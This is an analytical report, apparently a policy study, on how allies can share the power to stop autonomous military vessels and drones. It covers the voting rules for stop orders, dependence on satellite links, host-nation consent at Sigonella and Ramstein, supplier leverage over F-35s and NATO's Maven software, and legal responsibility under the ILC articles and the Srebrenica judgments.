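If any of the three holders may order a stop, the stop fails only when all three are out of reach, which has a probability of 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8 per cent. But each holder could also order a stop by mistake, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.98³, or 5.9 per cent. Under the two-of-three rule, all three are reachable in 51.2 per cent of cases and exactly two in 38.4 per cent, so a stop is possible in 89.6 per cent. A false stop then requires two holders to make the same mistake on one mission.

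On these figures, the two-of-three rule does better than the owner alone on both counts. The calculation omits the arguments for relying on the owner alone. The owner knows the machine best, a single holder leaves no doubt about who decides, and an enemy has only one post to deceive.

The choice between the other two designs depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose one mission in 100 needs a stop. Letting any one of the three holders stop the system alone is then better only if a missed stop does at least 60 times as much harm as a false one. A collision with a ferry does far more than 60 times the harm of making a vessel wait outside the lane for ten minutes, so in that case any one holder should be able to stop the vessel. If a false stop would destroy the vessel or open a gap in an air defence during an attack, two holders should have to agree.

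#### One satellite link for everyone

The calculation fails if the three holders depend on the same satellite link. In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, cut contact with two dozen of the US Navy's uncrewed boats off California and halted a test for almost an hour, according to NDTV's *Starlink Outage Hitting US Drone Tests Exposes Pentagon Dependence On SpaceX*. Extra holders would not have helped, because they could not have reached the boats either. Four months earlier, the Navy had also found it difficult to control many vehicles at once over Starlink, so a link may be least reliable when the most systems are at sea.

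A shared link can make a stop much less reliable even if the link rarely fails. Suppose it works 90 per cent of the time and, when it works, each holder answers in eight cases out of nine. Each holder is still reachable with probability 0.8. But a stop by any of the three now succeeds in 89.9 per cent of cases instead of 99.2, and a stop by two of the three in 86.9 per cent. If the link causes every failure, all three designs succeed in 80 per cent of cases, so the additional holders add nothing.

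False stops can have a common cause too. If all three holders wrongly believe that a vessel is about to ram a ferry because of one faulty radar feed, requiring two votes will not prevent a false stop. A second route for stop orders, such as a short-range radio on a nearby ship, would probably help more than a fourth holder. One holder should also have a source of information that the others do not use.

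#### The cost of a call home

A vessel moving at 30 knots covers about 4.6 kilometres during a five-minute call home. If the shipping lane is three kilometres away, an officer who needs those five minutes cannot stop the vessel before it reaches the lane, even if the telephone works reliably. The probability of 0.8 therefore depends on the deadline as well as on the holder. For an urgent stop, it could be close to zero for a ministry and close to one for the crew at the controls.

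Requiring two holders to agree makes this worse if the crew calls them one after the other. The vessel travels more than nine kilometres during two five-minute calls. A conference line that rings all three posts at once would save time, but the second holder would still have to understand the problem before agreeing.

#### Matching the design to the stop

No single design suits all six kinds of stop. The parties could divide them up as follows:

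- Any of the three may order the vessels to break off, slow down or wait outside the lane.
- The NATO commander or nation A may recall them without the other's consent.
- B's crew may take manual control at any time, and may cut an engine to prevent an accident.
- Destroying a vessel takes the agreement of both A and B, except in emergencies that they have described in advance.

National caveats should stay outside any vote. If A has barred its vessels from sending tracks to aircraft for targeting, the commander and B must not be able to outvote A when it orders those vessels to stop. A never transferred the power to give that order, and a two-of-three rule would in effect take it away. The same applies to B's limits on its own crew.

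### A common halt procedure

In Global Security Review, Oktenli proposes "shared reversion standards" that would let coalition forces halt any member's system through one tested procedure. Oktenli also calls for allies to agree in advance on how they will communicate, review and, where necessary, walk back an attack by an autonomous system.

A coalition needs a common stop procedure because two nations' stop controls may do different things, and an officer on a nearby ship may not know whom to call. With a common procedure, crews and officers could learn one set of terms and expect the same results from every system. Each owner would also have to demonstrate the halt before its system joined the force, which would reveal systems that cannot stop safely.

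However, different machines cannot all stop in the same way. A patrol vessel can wait in place and a helicopter drone can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and an underwater vehicle may not receive the order for hours. The standard should therefore specify the result of a stop order. Within a stated time, the system would release no weapon, drop its task and enter a safe state that its owner has described to the other participants.

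Oktenli does not discuss the greatest danger, which is that an enemy could trigger the halt. A single forged order, if accepted, could stop every nation's systems at once, perhaps minutes before an attack. An enemy could also capture a control station, or stage an incident that persuades an officer to order a halt, for instance by sending a fishing boat across a vessel's bow. If the systems also halt whenever they lose their communications link, an enemy could stop them by jamming it.

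Each added holder also increases the risk of a false halt. At the earlier error rate of 2 per cent, ten holders who can each halt the whole force would produce a false halt on about 18 per cent of missions, and 30 holders would produce one on about 45 per cent. A procedure that works well for three parties could be unworkable for a large coalition.

Some safeguards would reduce these dangers:

- Each halt order names particular systems, so no single message can stop the whole force.
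- The sender signs the order with its own key. If an enemy steals one nation's key, the others can cancel it and keep using theirs.
- The order expires after ten minutes unless the sender renews it.
- The halt leads only to a state from which the system can quickly resume. It never shuts down an engine or erases data.
- Systems that protect people from incoming missiles need two signatures.

Requiring signatures means that a ship without the right key could watch a vessel head for a ferry and be unable to stop it. The battery in the Patriot case similarly lacked some of the identification codes it needed. An unsigned voice call to B's crew should remain available for such cases, because the crew, unlike the vessel, can judge whether the caller is genuine.

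The proposal is worth adopting with these limits. Allies would gain most from common terms, safe states and tests, none of which requires a universal key. A single signal that halts everything would be simpler to teach, but it would become an enemy's most valuable target in the force.

### Testing a stop arrangement

A demonstration in which the crew knows the time of the stop shows that the button works. It reveals little about whether the right person will press it, so an exercise should also test the people and the links. Organizers could run these trials with the six vessels, using empty water and a simulated shipping lane:

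1. At 3 a.m., without warning, a vessel leaves its patrol area. B's crew has to notice and stop it.
2. The same thing happens while A's duty officer is away from the telephone.
3. The satellite link fails just after the crew sends a stop order, then returns 20 minutes later.
4. A orders a stop because of a caveat while the commander orders the vessels to continue.
5. A team playing the enemy sends a halt order with a stolen key.
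6. A vessel behaves strangely but correctly, for example by turning sharply to avoid a floating container. The crew should leave it alone.

For each trial, observers should record when the problem began, when someone noticed it, when the order went out and when the vessel reached a safe state. They should convert the total time into distance, because a vessel at 30 knots travels about 1.4 kilometres in 90 seconds. They should also time the restart.

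The sixth trial needs many repetitions. The inquiry into the Tornado's loss found that Patriot training had not focused on identifying false alarms. If every alarm in an exercise is real, crews learn to obey every alarm, so most events in a realistic exercise should need no stop.

Organizers need 29 successful tests in a row to show, with the usual 95 per cent confidence, that a post answers in time on at least 90 per cent of occasions. To show that it does so on at least 99 per cent, they need 299. No navy will stage 299 emergencies at sea, but a duty officer can make that many unannounced test calls in a year at almost no cost. Organizers can then focus the trials at sea on the vessels, the links and disputes between the holders.

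Hawley also warns, from the Patriot tests, that poorly trained participants make the results unreliable and that questionnaires are a weak substitute for measuring what operators do. People new to a system may not know what they are missing. These trials should use the crews who will serve on the operation, with the training they will have when they serve. A and B should repeat the trials after any change to the software, the control station or the list of people who have the power to stop the system.

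## Host nations, supplier nations and companies that can cut a system off

A list by Nations A and B of every officer who may stop the six patrol vessels would still omit several parties that can end the patrol. Nation C could withdraw its permission for the vessels to work in its waters. The country that makes the vessels' navigation units could stop sending spares, and the company that runs their satellite link could refuse service. The NATO maritime commander has no authority over any of these parties and can only ask them to reconsider.

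### Italy's consent at Sigonella

NATO bases its own surveillance drones at Sigonella in Sicily, which also hosts American forces. Italy at first let the United States fly only unarmed surveillance drones from there, according to Military Times' *As Libya mission intensifies, Italy OKs U.S. to fly armed drone missions* (2016). In January 2016 the two governments agreed that the American drones could carry weapons for defensive operations, such as protecting American personnel.

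An Italian defence ministry official said in the Jerusalem Post's *Italy agrees to let anti-Islamic State drones depart from Sicily* that Italy would decide on each departure separately and approve it only if the mission aimed to protect people on the ground. The agreement did not cover offensive action, such as the attack a few days earlier on a suspected militant camp at Sabratha in Libya.

Italy can therefore stop an armed drone from taking off, but it has much less control once the drone is in the air. An American commander might launch a drone to protect a team of soldiers and three hours later want to attack a camp with it. Italy's main response would be to refuse the next flight, since turning away an armed drone that needs to land would be dangerous. An agreement could give Italy more control by making its approval of a flight lapse when the mission changes.

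Italian ministers have described the decision differently. In 2016 the foreign minister, Paolo Gentiloni, told the Italian news agency ANSA (2016) that the defence minister would evaluate each case and that parliament did not need to be specifically notified. Ten years later Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni told parliament that the agreements, which date from 1954, cover logistics and operations that do not involve bombing, and that any other use "depends on parliament", as reported by Kington (2026) in *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover*. The two statements may be consistent if Italy treats protective drone flights as part of the existing agreements. In that case, whether the defence minister or parliament decides depends on whether a flight is classed as defensive, although the drone fires the same missile either way.

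In late March 2026, during the American and Israeli war against Iran, Italy refused to let US military aircraft land at Sigonella on their way to the Middle East. The request arrived after the aircraft had left the United States, which a government source told Kington was too late for parliament to approve it. Schumann (2026), in *Why did Italy deny US bombers access to an Italian airbase?*, treats the refusal as procedural, while Kington also points to unease in the government and to the majority of Italian voters who opposed the war. Both accounts could be right, because a rule on prior approval lets a reluctant government refuse a flight without taking a public position on the war.

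### Germany and the Ramstein relay

In Germany's case, data pass through its territory on the way to aircraft elsewhere. American drones over Yemen typically took off from Djibouti, with pilots in the United States. Talmon (2021), in *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use*, explains that the pilots' commands travelled by fibre-optic cable to Ramstein Air Base in southern Germany and then by satellite to the drone. Data from the drone returned by the same route. The pilots needed such a relay because of the Earth's curvature.

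American forces told the German defence ministry about the relay, including its use for armed drones, in April 2010 and November 2011. Germany raised no objection, according to Frau and Brunner (2026), in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein*. In 2014 Yemenis whose relatives had died in a drone strike sued to make the German government stop this use of the base.

The courts disagreed about how much the German government had to do. In 2019 a court in Münster ordered it to make sure that the United States complied with international law when it used Ramstein for strikes in Yemen, but did not order a ban. The Federal Administrative Court overturned that decision in 2020. It held that the government had a duty to act only if there was a pattern of actual violations, and that its consultations with the United States and the assurances it received would in any case have been enough.

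The Federal Constitutional Court rejected the Yemenis' complaint on 15 July 2025 but accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad. The duty requires both a "sufficient connection" to German state authority and "a serious danger of systematic violation" of international law, in the English wording given by the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen* (2025). The judges also give considerable weight to the German government's legal view, as long as it is defensible.

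News reports differ from the legal commentary on why the complaint failed. Urbancik's *What role does the US base in Germany's Ramstein play in* (2026) reports that the duty does not extend to situations in which Germany takes no direct part. Frau and Brunner, who work through the judgment itself, give the better account. They report that the relay did create a sufficient connection, because it was permanent infrastructure on German soil with a central role in the strikes. The complaint failed because the judges found no serious danger of systematic violations, which was the other condition. A host therefore cannot assume it has no responsibility just because foreign personnel run the equipment. DW's *US drone war* (2025) likewise concluded that the ruling had not absolved Berlin of all responsibility.

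The case concerned Germany's legal obligations, but Germany is free to do much more. Ramstein is German territory, and Germany could unilaterally end the treaty on stationing foreign forces, according to *Rechtsfragen zur US-Militärbasis Ramstein* (2017), a note from the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages). The note warns of serious consequences for foreign and security policy, partly because other countries are also parties to the treaty. A smaller step would be to ban particular uses of the base. Urbancik writes that the government could do this and that it would make drone attacks harder to carry out.

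| | Italy at Sigonella | Germany at Ramstein |
|---|---|---|
| What the host provides | A runway | The site of a relay for drones that fly elsewhere |
| What it could legally halt | Any armed departure | Use of the base for drone strikes, or the whole stationing arrangement |
| What it could halt in practice | A drone that has not taken off | The control link, if it can close the station or cut the cable |
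| Main weakness | Little control over a drone in the air | Too little information to judge a single mission |

The last entry for Germany is based on Talmon, who notes that the drone operations were typically outside German control and that American authorities were highly unlikely to share the necessary information. Even with that information, cutting the relay during a flight would be a crude way to intervene, because the drone would follow lost-link settings that American planners had chosen. The United States might also move the relay to another country later. A host that wants to end an operation safely should refuse new missions and let current flights finish.

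Other hosts made different decisions during the war with Iran. Germany let the United States use Ramstein, while Spain closed its bases and airspace to aircraft involved in the war. Britain allowed the use of its bases only to defend countries that Iran had attacked, according to the Bundestag (2026). An operation that depends on one host can therefore stop because of a political decision its commander has no part in.

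For the six vessels, A and B should ask C to list the tasks it permits, the shore equipment it covers and the notice it will give before withdrawing consent. Twelve hours' notice might give the vessels enough time to leave C's waters. C also needs a direct line to B's crew. Without one, it could stop a vessel only by sending a ship to block it.

### Whether Washington can disable an ally's F-35s

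The best-documented argument about a supplier's power concerns the F-35, an American stealth fighter that 20 countries have bought or helped to develop. In March 2025 news outlets across Europe asked whether Washington could disable the jets remotely. The Pentagon's F-35 office replied on 18 March that "there is no kill switch". The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, includes the statement in *There Is No Kill Switch* on its website. Breaking Defense reported that two allies had just said they were reconsidering future fighter purchases.

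Belgium's chief of defence, General Frederik Vansina, had already said that he had no indication of such a switch and that the F-35 "is not a remote-controlled aircraft". The Swiss defence department said that nobody could block the jets by interfering with their electronics from outside. All these officials had reasons to defend the aircraft, but TWZ, a defence news site critical of the programme's dependence on the United States, also found no evidence of a switch in *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*.

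TWZ argues that Washington would not need one because it could withhold the support the jets rely on. The table follows TWZ's account, but the last column is an estimate.

| What the supplier could withhold | Effect on the F-35 | How soon it would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the support network | Ground crews lose the system that manages parts and loads mission data | Within the next few missions |
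| New mission data | Pilots plan routes with old information about enemy air defences | When the enemy moves or changes its radars |
| Spare parts and repairs | Jets stay on the ground as components fail | As national stocks run out |
| Satellite communications | Pilots lose contact beyond the horizon | At once |

Mission data files include the information the aircraft needs to recognize and avoid enemy radars. An American unit programs and tests these files for customers such as Italy, Norway and Poland. The customers pay the full cost, but US policy bars them from running independent tests outside the United States. Many electronic components are sealed, so owners must send them to designated facilities for repair.

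Some customers have tried to reduce this dependence. Britain wanted its own laboratory for programming mission data and renewed its request in 2006. The United States refused in 2009, according to the aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted by TWZ. Israel is the only operator that has negotiated the right to work outside the support network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance independently, though it still needs spare parts from abroad.

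In Fortune's *Trump's trade war could claim a new victim* (2025), an expert named Wheeler said that delayed updates could make a jet or a whole fleet inoperable. Lockheed Martin replied that it delivers all the infrastructure and data that customers need to sustain their aircraft. The company's statement may be accurate without addressing Wheeler's concern about what happens if those deliveries end.

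There is a precedent for excluding a country from the F-35 programme, but not for grounding jets already in service. In 2019 the United States, with support from other partners, removed Turkey from the programme because it had bought Russian S-400 air-defence missiles. Turkey did not receive F-35s it had already paid for, and Turkish companies lost their place in the supply chain.

On this evidence, Washington probably cannot stop an ally's F-35 mid-flight, but it could make the fleet much less useful over a longer war. An ally could probably complete an urgent mission against American wishes, but then find it harder to repeat.

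### The pause in support for Ukraine

A supplier can withdraw support quickly, as the United States did in March 2025 when it stopped military aid and intelligence sharing for Ukraine. TWZ identifies this as one reason the F-35 rumours returned. The United States lifted both suspensions on 11 March after talks with Ukraine in Saudi Arabia.

Weapons still work during an intelligence pause, but a drone may have no current target, and its crew may not know where enemy air defences have moved. Intelligence also loses its value much faster than a stock of ammunition runs down. An army can fire shells delivered last year, but a week-old report on a moving launcher may be useless.

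The same could happen to the cable patrol. If B's crew learns from an ally's satellites which freighters have turned off their tracking signals, losing that information would leave six working vessels searching a large area more or less at random. A and B should run part of an exercise without allied intelligence to find out how much the patrol depends on it.

### What changes when the aircraft is autonomous

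A drone is built to accept commands by radio, so General Vansina's reassurance does not apply to it. The supplier may also have added private messages, which NATO's draft standard for uncrewed aircraft allows. An owner that cannot inspect the software has to trust that none of those messages ends a flight or locks the controls.

Recognition software creates another dependence on the supplier. An autonomous aircraft may fail to recognize a new type of enemy drone until someone retrains its software, whereas a pilot with old mission data can still look out of the cockpit and make a judgement. If only the supplier can do the retraining, the owner's authority to change the software is of little practical use. To retrain it independently, the owner would need not only the source code but also the trained model, suitable training data, and the tools and computers to produce a new version.

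Autonomous aircraft may also depend on the suppliers of the crewed jets that direct them. TWZ reports that engineers are working on the F-35's ability to direct accompanying drones. An ally could buy such drones from a European company and still be unable to use them as planned if its F-35s lost their data links. Buying a second type of drone would then do little to protect the ally.

Joint development reduces any one country's control over a system but can increase the number of countries that have some control. Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a fighter together, as are France, Germany and Spain. If three partners built an autonomous aircraft this way, one might write the navigation software, another make the engine and the third supply the radio. Each could then stop the others' aircraft by withholding its part. Partners can limit this risk at the start by giving each government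 the full technical data and the right to have every component made elsewhere if a partner withdraws.

Courts may also force a supplier nation to stop deliveries. Frau and Brunner report that in February 2026 the German Constitutional Court declined to hear a complaint about arms exports to Israel, but relied on the Ramstein judgment in its reasoning. A future court could conceivably require Germany to stop supplying parts that its government would prefer to send.

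### Palantir's software in NATO's headquarters

On 25 March 2025 NATO's communications agency (NCIA) completed its purchase of the Maven Smart System from Palantir, an American software company. The system is intended for Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that SACEUR commands (NCIA, *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system*, 2025). It combines military data and uses AI to help staff understand a situation and plan.

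NATO bought Palantir's Maven unusually fast. Rozouvan reports in *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* that the allies agreed to buy from a single supplier and that the purchase took six months. A NATO representative said nine member nations were already using the software. Breaking Defense's *NATO picks Palantir's Maven AI for military planning amid trans-Atlantic tension* (2025) reports that NATO did not disclose the contract's value.

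NATO has since come to rely more on the software. In March 2026 a deputy commander at Norfolk said NATO was introducing it in all its operational headquarters, Janes (2026) reported. It reached full operational capability on 22 June, with security approval for classified networks. Colonel Arnel David, who directs the project, said NATO had built and deployed more than 50 applications on it during 2025, according to Janes (2026). These applications are useful to staff, but they also make it harder to change supplier, because NATO might have to rebuild them on another company's software.

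The Joint Warfare Centre (2025), a NATO training headquarters in Norway, describes the software as "developed, delivered and implemented" by Palantir, but does not establish whether the company can suspend it. Palantir might be able to do so even if the software is approved for classified networks, because a supplier without remote access might still control updates, licence renewals or the only engineers who can repair a serious fault. The contract should state the grounds for suspending service, the notice required and the functions that must continue during a dispute. American law could also restrict what Palantir may do for a foreign customer, whatever the company has promised.

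If Maven went down, the six vessels would continue their patrol, because B's crew would still control them. But if the maritime commander was following the vessels through Maven, he or she could no longer see where they were. A company's failure or refusal could therefore weaken the commander's power to stop a system without affecting the system itself. The headquarters should keep a separate display of the vessels' positions and a telephone line to B's control station.

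NATO was more cautious with its air command-and-control software. NCIA's *NATO accelerates transformation of air command and control with key contract awards* reports that three companies, Anduril, Palantir and Athea, won contracts to test their products in NATO's environments before NATO chooses one. Competition strengthens NATO's position in negotiating the final contract, but NATO loses much of that advantage once it picks a winner. The design's open standards may protect NATO for longer, because another company could use the same data if NATO wanted to switch.

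### Companies that run satellite links

A satellite company can cut off a system faster than almost any other supplier. The Starlink outage that left American test boats without a link in August 2025 was a fault, but a network operator can deliberately cause the same loss by refusing to serve a terminal or an area. It might refuse because a bill is unpaid, a government orders it to, it suspects an enemy has captured the terminal, or it wants to stay out of an attack.

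The owner and operator may have no contract with that company. A could buy the link from a reseller that buys capacity from the company, and the company could change its terms of use without telling B's crew. Anyone drafting the arrangement should trace the service back to the company that runs the satellites and find out which government regulates it. Two subscriptions from different resellers provide no protection against a cutoff by that company if both use its network.

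### Remedies and their costs

Complete independence is rarely affordable. The Swiss defence department said independence would require Switzerland to develop its weapons and all their components at home, which it called neither realistic nor economically viable. Justin Bronk of the think tank RUSI said Britain would need a decade and "vast investment" to build a credible force without the F-35. The measures in the table reduce specific dependencies instead.

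| Dependence | Remedy | Main cost | Why the other party may keep control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A host's base or relay | A second site in another country; advance approval of listed missions | Duplicate equipment and staff | Its government wants to judge each mission |
| Software | Source code, trained models and the right to change them | Engineers, computers and safety tests | Trade secrets, export controls and fear of unsafe changes |
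| Mission data | A national or shared programming centre | Specialists, test equipment and intelligence | Secrecy about sensors and enemy radars |
| Spare parts | A stockpile and local repair | Money tied up in parts that age | Repair income and secret components |
| Command software | A data centre that the user controls; a second supplier that can read the same data | Extra staff, or two systems to maintain | A single version is easier to support and secure |
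| Satellite link | A second network under a different company and government | Another antenna and subscription on every vessel | Legal duties and fear of involvement in a war |

A stockpile suits failures that occur at a predictable rate. Suppose each vessel has a navigation unit that fails at random about once in 2,000 hours, and all six vessels run day and night for six months. A should expect about 13 failures. If the supplier replaces each failed unit within two weeks, A needs three spares to have at least a 95 per cent chance of covering failures until the replacements arrive. It needs 19 to have the same chance of covering the whole six months without the supplier. The 16 extra units may be cheap if they are for small vessels but very expensive if they are for stealth fighters.

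A neutral third party can hold the software's source code and release it if the supplier ends support. This lets the supplier keep its code secret in normal times and costs much less than a national development team. But the arrangement fails easily if nobody on the buyer's side has ever built a working version from the code, because the first attempt will then come during a crisis. A should build and test a working version before it accepts the vessels, and again after each major update.

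Governments also need to decide which dependence to reduce first. Bronk argued that if a country relies on the United States for targeting, satellite communications and munitions, the F-35's mission data are not its main problem. Similarly, A would gain little from a second satellite network if both networks ran through one ground station in C.

Some of a supplier's reasons for keeping control also protect the buyer. A supplier that controls updates can correct a dangerous fault in every vessel at once, and a remote lock could stop an enemy from using a stolen vessel. Dependence can also be mutual. Greg Bagwell, a former Royal Air Force officer, pointed out that the British company BAE Systems earned 42 per cent of its revenue in the United States in 2023. That gives both governments a reason to avoid a complete break, but it protects little against a short pause. A supplier's lock may be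 acceptable if A knows that it exists, holds one of the two keys needed to use it, and has told B and the NATO commander about it.

### A checklist for hidden off switches

A and B could work through these checks before accepting the vessels, and again after any major change to the software or suppliers:

- **Disconnect the supplier.** Run a vessel for 30 days without the supplier's network, staff or updates, and record what stops working.
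- **Move the clock forward.** Set a test vessel's clock a year ahead to find licences, certificates and encryption keys that expire.
- **List every command.** Ask for all the messages the vessel accepts, including the manufacturer's private ones, and find out who holds the keys to send them.
- **Refuse an update.** Check that the vessel still works with the old software and that the crew can restore it after a bad update.
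- **Follow the data.** Trace each satellite, cable, relay and data centre to a company and a government.
- **Find the sealed parts.** Identify components that only the supplier can repair, and count how long the spares would last.
- **Read the grounds for suspension.** Look in contracts, export licences and host-nation permits for conditions that let someone end support, and for the notice they must give.
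- **Get a written declaration.** Have the supplier list every function that it or its government can disable, with penalties for leaving one out.

These tests can miss a command that works only with a secret code. An independent review of the source code may find it, provided the reviewers build the software themselves and confirm that the same version runs on the vessels.

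## Who answers for harm done by a shared system

A government that can direct, supply or switch off a shared system may have to answer for unlawful harm the system causes. Most of the rules come from two sets of articles by the International Law Commission (ILC), a United Nations body of legal experts. The 2001 articles cover states, and the 2011 articles cover international organizations such as NATO. Neither set is binding in itself, but courts rely on both.

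Goddard explains that a state is responsible only if the conduct counts in law as its own act (attribution) and breaches one of its own obligations. Courts judge breach separately for each state, so if two nations attack together with a weapon that only one of them has renounced by treaty, the attack may be unlawful for that nation and lawful for the other.

### Lending forces to another state or to NATO

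A state's armed forces are among its organs, the people and bodies that act for it. The state answers for what they do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders. Lending them to another state or an international organization rarely changes this.

Article 6 of the 2001 articles covers an organ that one state places at another's disposal. According to the text in the ICRC's *International Law Commission Report*, the borrowing state answers for the organ's conduct if the organ is exercising the borrower's governmental authority. The ILC's commentary adds that the organ must be under the borrower's exclusive direction and control. Goddard finds it hard to imagine armed forces meeting that condition, because lenders keep so much control over them.

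The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar result in *Jaloud v. Netherlands* (2014), which concerned Dutch troops in Iraq under the operational control of a British headquarters. The court attributed their conduct to the Netherlands, which had kept full command and set its own rules on the use of force.

Under Article 7 of the 2011 articles, an international organization answers for the conduct of an organ lent to it by a state if the organization has "effective control" over that conduct. The ILC's commentary makes this depend on factual control over the specific act. A letter transferring operational control to NATO is therefore useful but not conclusive evidence.

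The European court has not always used this test. *Saramati* (2007) concerned a detention by the NATO-led force in Kosovo. The court found that NATO had effective command of operational matters, although the contributing nations kept authority over discipline and supplied their own equipment. But it attributed the detention to the United Nations, because the Security Council had "ultimate authority and control". The ILC objected that ultimate control hardly implies any role in the act. In *Al-Jedda* (2011), the court refused to attribute a British detention in Iraq to the United Nations. Goddard sees signs that states now find it harder to pass responsibility upwards.

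### A machine with or without its crew

The 2001 articles refer to organs and do not mention equipment. The UN's edition of them reprints a 2007 passage in which the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, described organs as the individuals and bodies that make up a state and "act on its behalf". An uncrewed vessel on its own probably falls outside that description, because in law it is property, like a rifle, even if its software sets a course that nobody ordered.

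The people in a unit that uses an autonomous vessel already answer through their own state for how they use it, so little would change in practice if the vessel were treated as belonging to the unit and therefore as part of a collective body, though one could argue for this. The table applies the articles to four arrangements. Apart from the rule on companies, its entries are inferences.

| What the owning nation provides | Who is the organ | Who probably answers |
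|---|---|---|
| A vessel and its crew | The crew, which remains the owner's organ | The owner, perhaps together with the borrower or NATO |
| A vessel that another nation's crew operates | The operating nation's crew | The operating nation, perhaps together with NATO; the owner for any unlawful aid |
| A vessel, with engineers who keep changing its software | The engineers, for their own changes | The owner, for harm that an unlawful change causes |
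| A vessel that a private company operates | The company, if national law gives it governmental powers | The state that gave it those powers, when the company is using them |

The ILC's example for the last row is a railway company with police powers. The state answers for the company's policing but not for its ticket sales. A company that only collects pictures of the sea might also fall outside the rule, though a state can still answer for a company that acts on its instructions or under its control.

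### The Srebrenica cases

The most important judgments on shared control concern soldiers. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces captured the town of Srebrenica, where a Dutch battalion, Dutchbat, was serving under the United Nations. More than 5,000 refugees entered the battalion's compound. On 13 July, Dutchbat made the parents and brother of Hasan Nuhanović, a UN interpreter, leave the compound, along with Rizo Mustafić, an electrician who worked there. Bosnian Serb forces or allied paramilitaries killed all four. Dutchbat's officers had already received reports of murdered men and violent interrogations when the battalion made them leave.

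Nuhanović and Mustafić's family sued the Dutch state. A district court dismissed their claims in 2008 because the United Nations had operational command and control of the battalion, according to the International Crimes Database's *The State of the Netherlands v. Hasan Nuhanović*.

The Court of Appeal in The Hague (2011) reversed that decision. It held that effective control depends on who gave instructions or, if nobody gave a specific one, on who had the power to prevent the conduct. Two of the most senior Dutch officers had agreed on the evacuation with the UN commander in Zagreb, and the defence minister had ordered Dutchbat not to help separate the men from the other refugees. The judges found that the Dutch government could have prevented the expulsions if it had known about them.

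In September 2013, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2013) upheld the result in both cases. Its reasoning on control has three parts:

- **Dual attribution is possible.** International law allows a court to attribute the same act to an organization and a state. The judges did not decide whether the United Nations also had effective control, because the Dutch state could be responsible either way.
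- **A state need not override the organization.** It can have effective control without cutting across the UN chain of command or exercising independent operational command.
- **Facts decide.** A court must look at factual control over the specific conduct, in light of all the circumstances.

The judges mentioned several facts, including the failure of the original mission, the joint decision to evacuate, the government's actual exercise of control and its ability to prevent the expulsions. They did not say that the ability to prevent an act would be enough on its own.

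Goddard read the judgment more broadly in 2017, as meaning that effective control could arise from a notional ability to prevent conduct. On that reading, states that keep the right to withdraw could hardly ever lose effective control. The Dutch government had told parliament in January 2014 that the rulings were closely tied to their facts. It had an obvious interest in this narrow reading, but a later case supported the reading.

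Relatives of other victims brought that case, arguing that the state had effective control of Dutchbat's earlier actions because it could have prevented them. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) rejected this as a mistake of law. It held that effective control requires "actual participation of and directions given by that State", and that keeping disciplinary powers was not enough either.

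The two rulings rest on different articles. In 2013 the court relied mainly on Article 7 of the 2011 articles. In 2019 the parties agreed that Dutchbat was a UN organ, so the court applied the 2001 rule on people who act under a state's direction or control. But the 2019 judgment cites the 2013 judgments for the test of factual control, which suggests that the court saw no conflict between them.

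### An off switch that nobody uses

Suppose the owning nation's duty officer has the right and the means to stop a lent vessel, sees that it is about to cause unlawful harm, and does nothing.

The case for holding the owner responsible draws on *Killings at Srebrenica, Effective Control, and the Power to Prevent Unlawful Conduct* (Dannenbaum, 2012), which argues that effective control includes the capacity to prevent wrongdoing, provided the state can do so lawfully. An off switch fits that argument better than the right to bring troops home does, because it acts on one vessel at one moment. The rule would also assign responsibility for a failure to a party that could have avoided it.

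The 2019 judgment supports the opposite view, since an owner who does not use a switch neither takes part nor gives directions. The power to halt a vessel is also much narrower than the power to choose its route or target. If having a working switch were enough to establish responsibility, every ally with a key to a common halt procedure could become responsible for every system in the force.

The second view has better legal support, although a Dutch ruling does not bind other countries' courts. However, this view only prevents a court from attributing the vessel's conduct to the owner. The duty officer is an organ of the owning nation, so the officer's failure to act is that nation's own conduct. The outcome then depends on whether the nation had a duty to act.

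A human rights treaty might impose that duty. In the Ramstein case, Germany's Constitutional Court required a serious danger of systematic violations before such a duty would arise. One unexpected malfunction would hardly meet that standard, but repeated harm from a fault the owner knew about might.

The owner's involvement in the mission also matters. A nation that holds a key but sees nothing of the mission has a strong case against being held responsible, but if it watches live video, approves the settings and telephones the crew with instructions, it looks more like the Dutch government in July 1995. Courts may also consider how much time the owner had to act. The Supreme Court of the Netherlands' press release *State responsible for death of three Muslim men in Srebrenica* (2013) says that judges must take account of decisions made under great pressure in war, but that the court rejected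 the state's plea for general judicial restraint.

Compensation may depend on how likely a stop order was to prevent the harm. In the later Srebrenica case, the appeal court found that about 350 men would have had a 30 per cent chance of escaping if Dutchbat had let them stay in the compound, and awarded their relatives compensation for 30 per cent of the damage. The Supreme Court reduced the figure to 10 per cent. Under similar reasoning, an owner might pay little for failing to send a stop order that would probably have arrived too late.

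#### The incentive to give up the switch

A rule that penalizes the holder of a switch could make shared systems less safe. Suppose a fleet would cause an average of 10 million euros of harm a year if its owner can't switch it off, and 2 million if the owner can. If owners are liable for half the harm when they have a switch and for none when they don't, this owner pays 1 million a year with the switch. Removing it would save the owner that 1 million but cause an additional 8 million of harm a year.

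An owner could also keep a secret lock, or keep the switch but stop watching the video. A secret lock is especially dangerous because the other parties cannot ask the owner to use it in an emergency.

The parties cannot remove an injured person's rights by agreeing that having a switch creates no responsibility, but they can decide how to divide any compensation among themselves. If the owner in the example paid 30 per cent of the damage whether or not it had a switch, it would pay 600,000 euros with one and 3 million without, so it would have good reason to keep the switch. The agreement could add that nobody pays extra for an unnecessary stop ordered in good faith, and that a party that hid a stop function pays in full for any harm the function could have prevented.

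### Helping another state to break the law

A state can be responsible for its help even when another state commits the harmful act. Article 16 of the 2001 articles covers aid such as bases, supplies and intelligence. The help must contribute significantly to the unlawful act, but it need not be essential.

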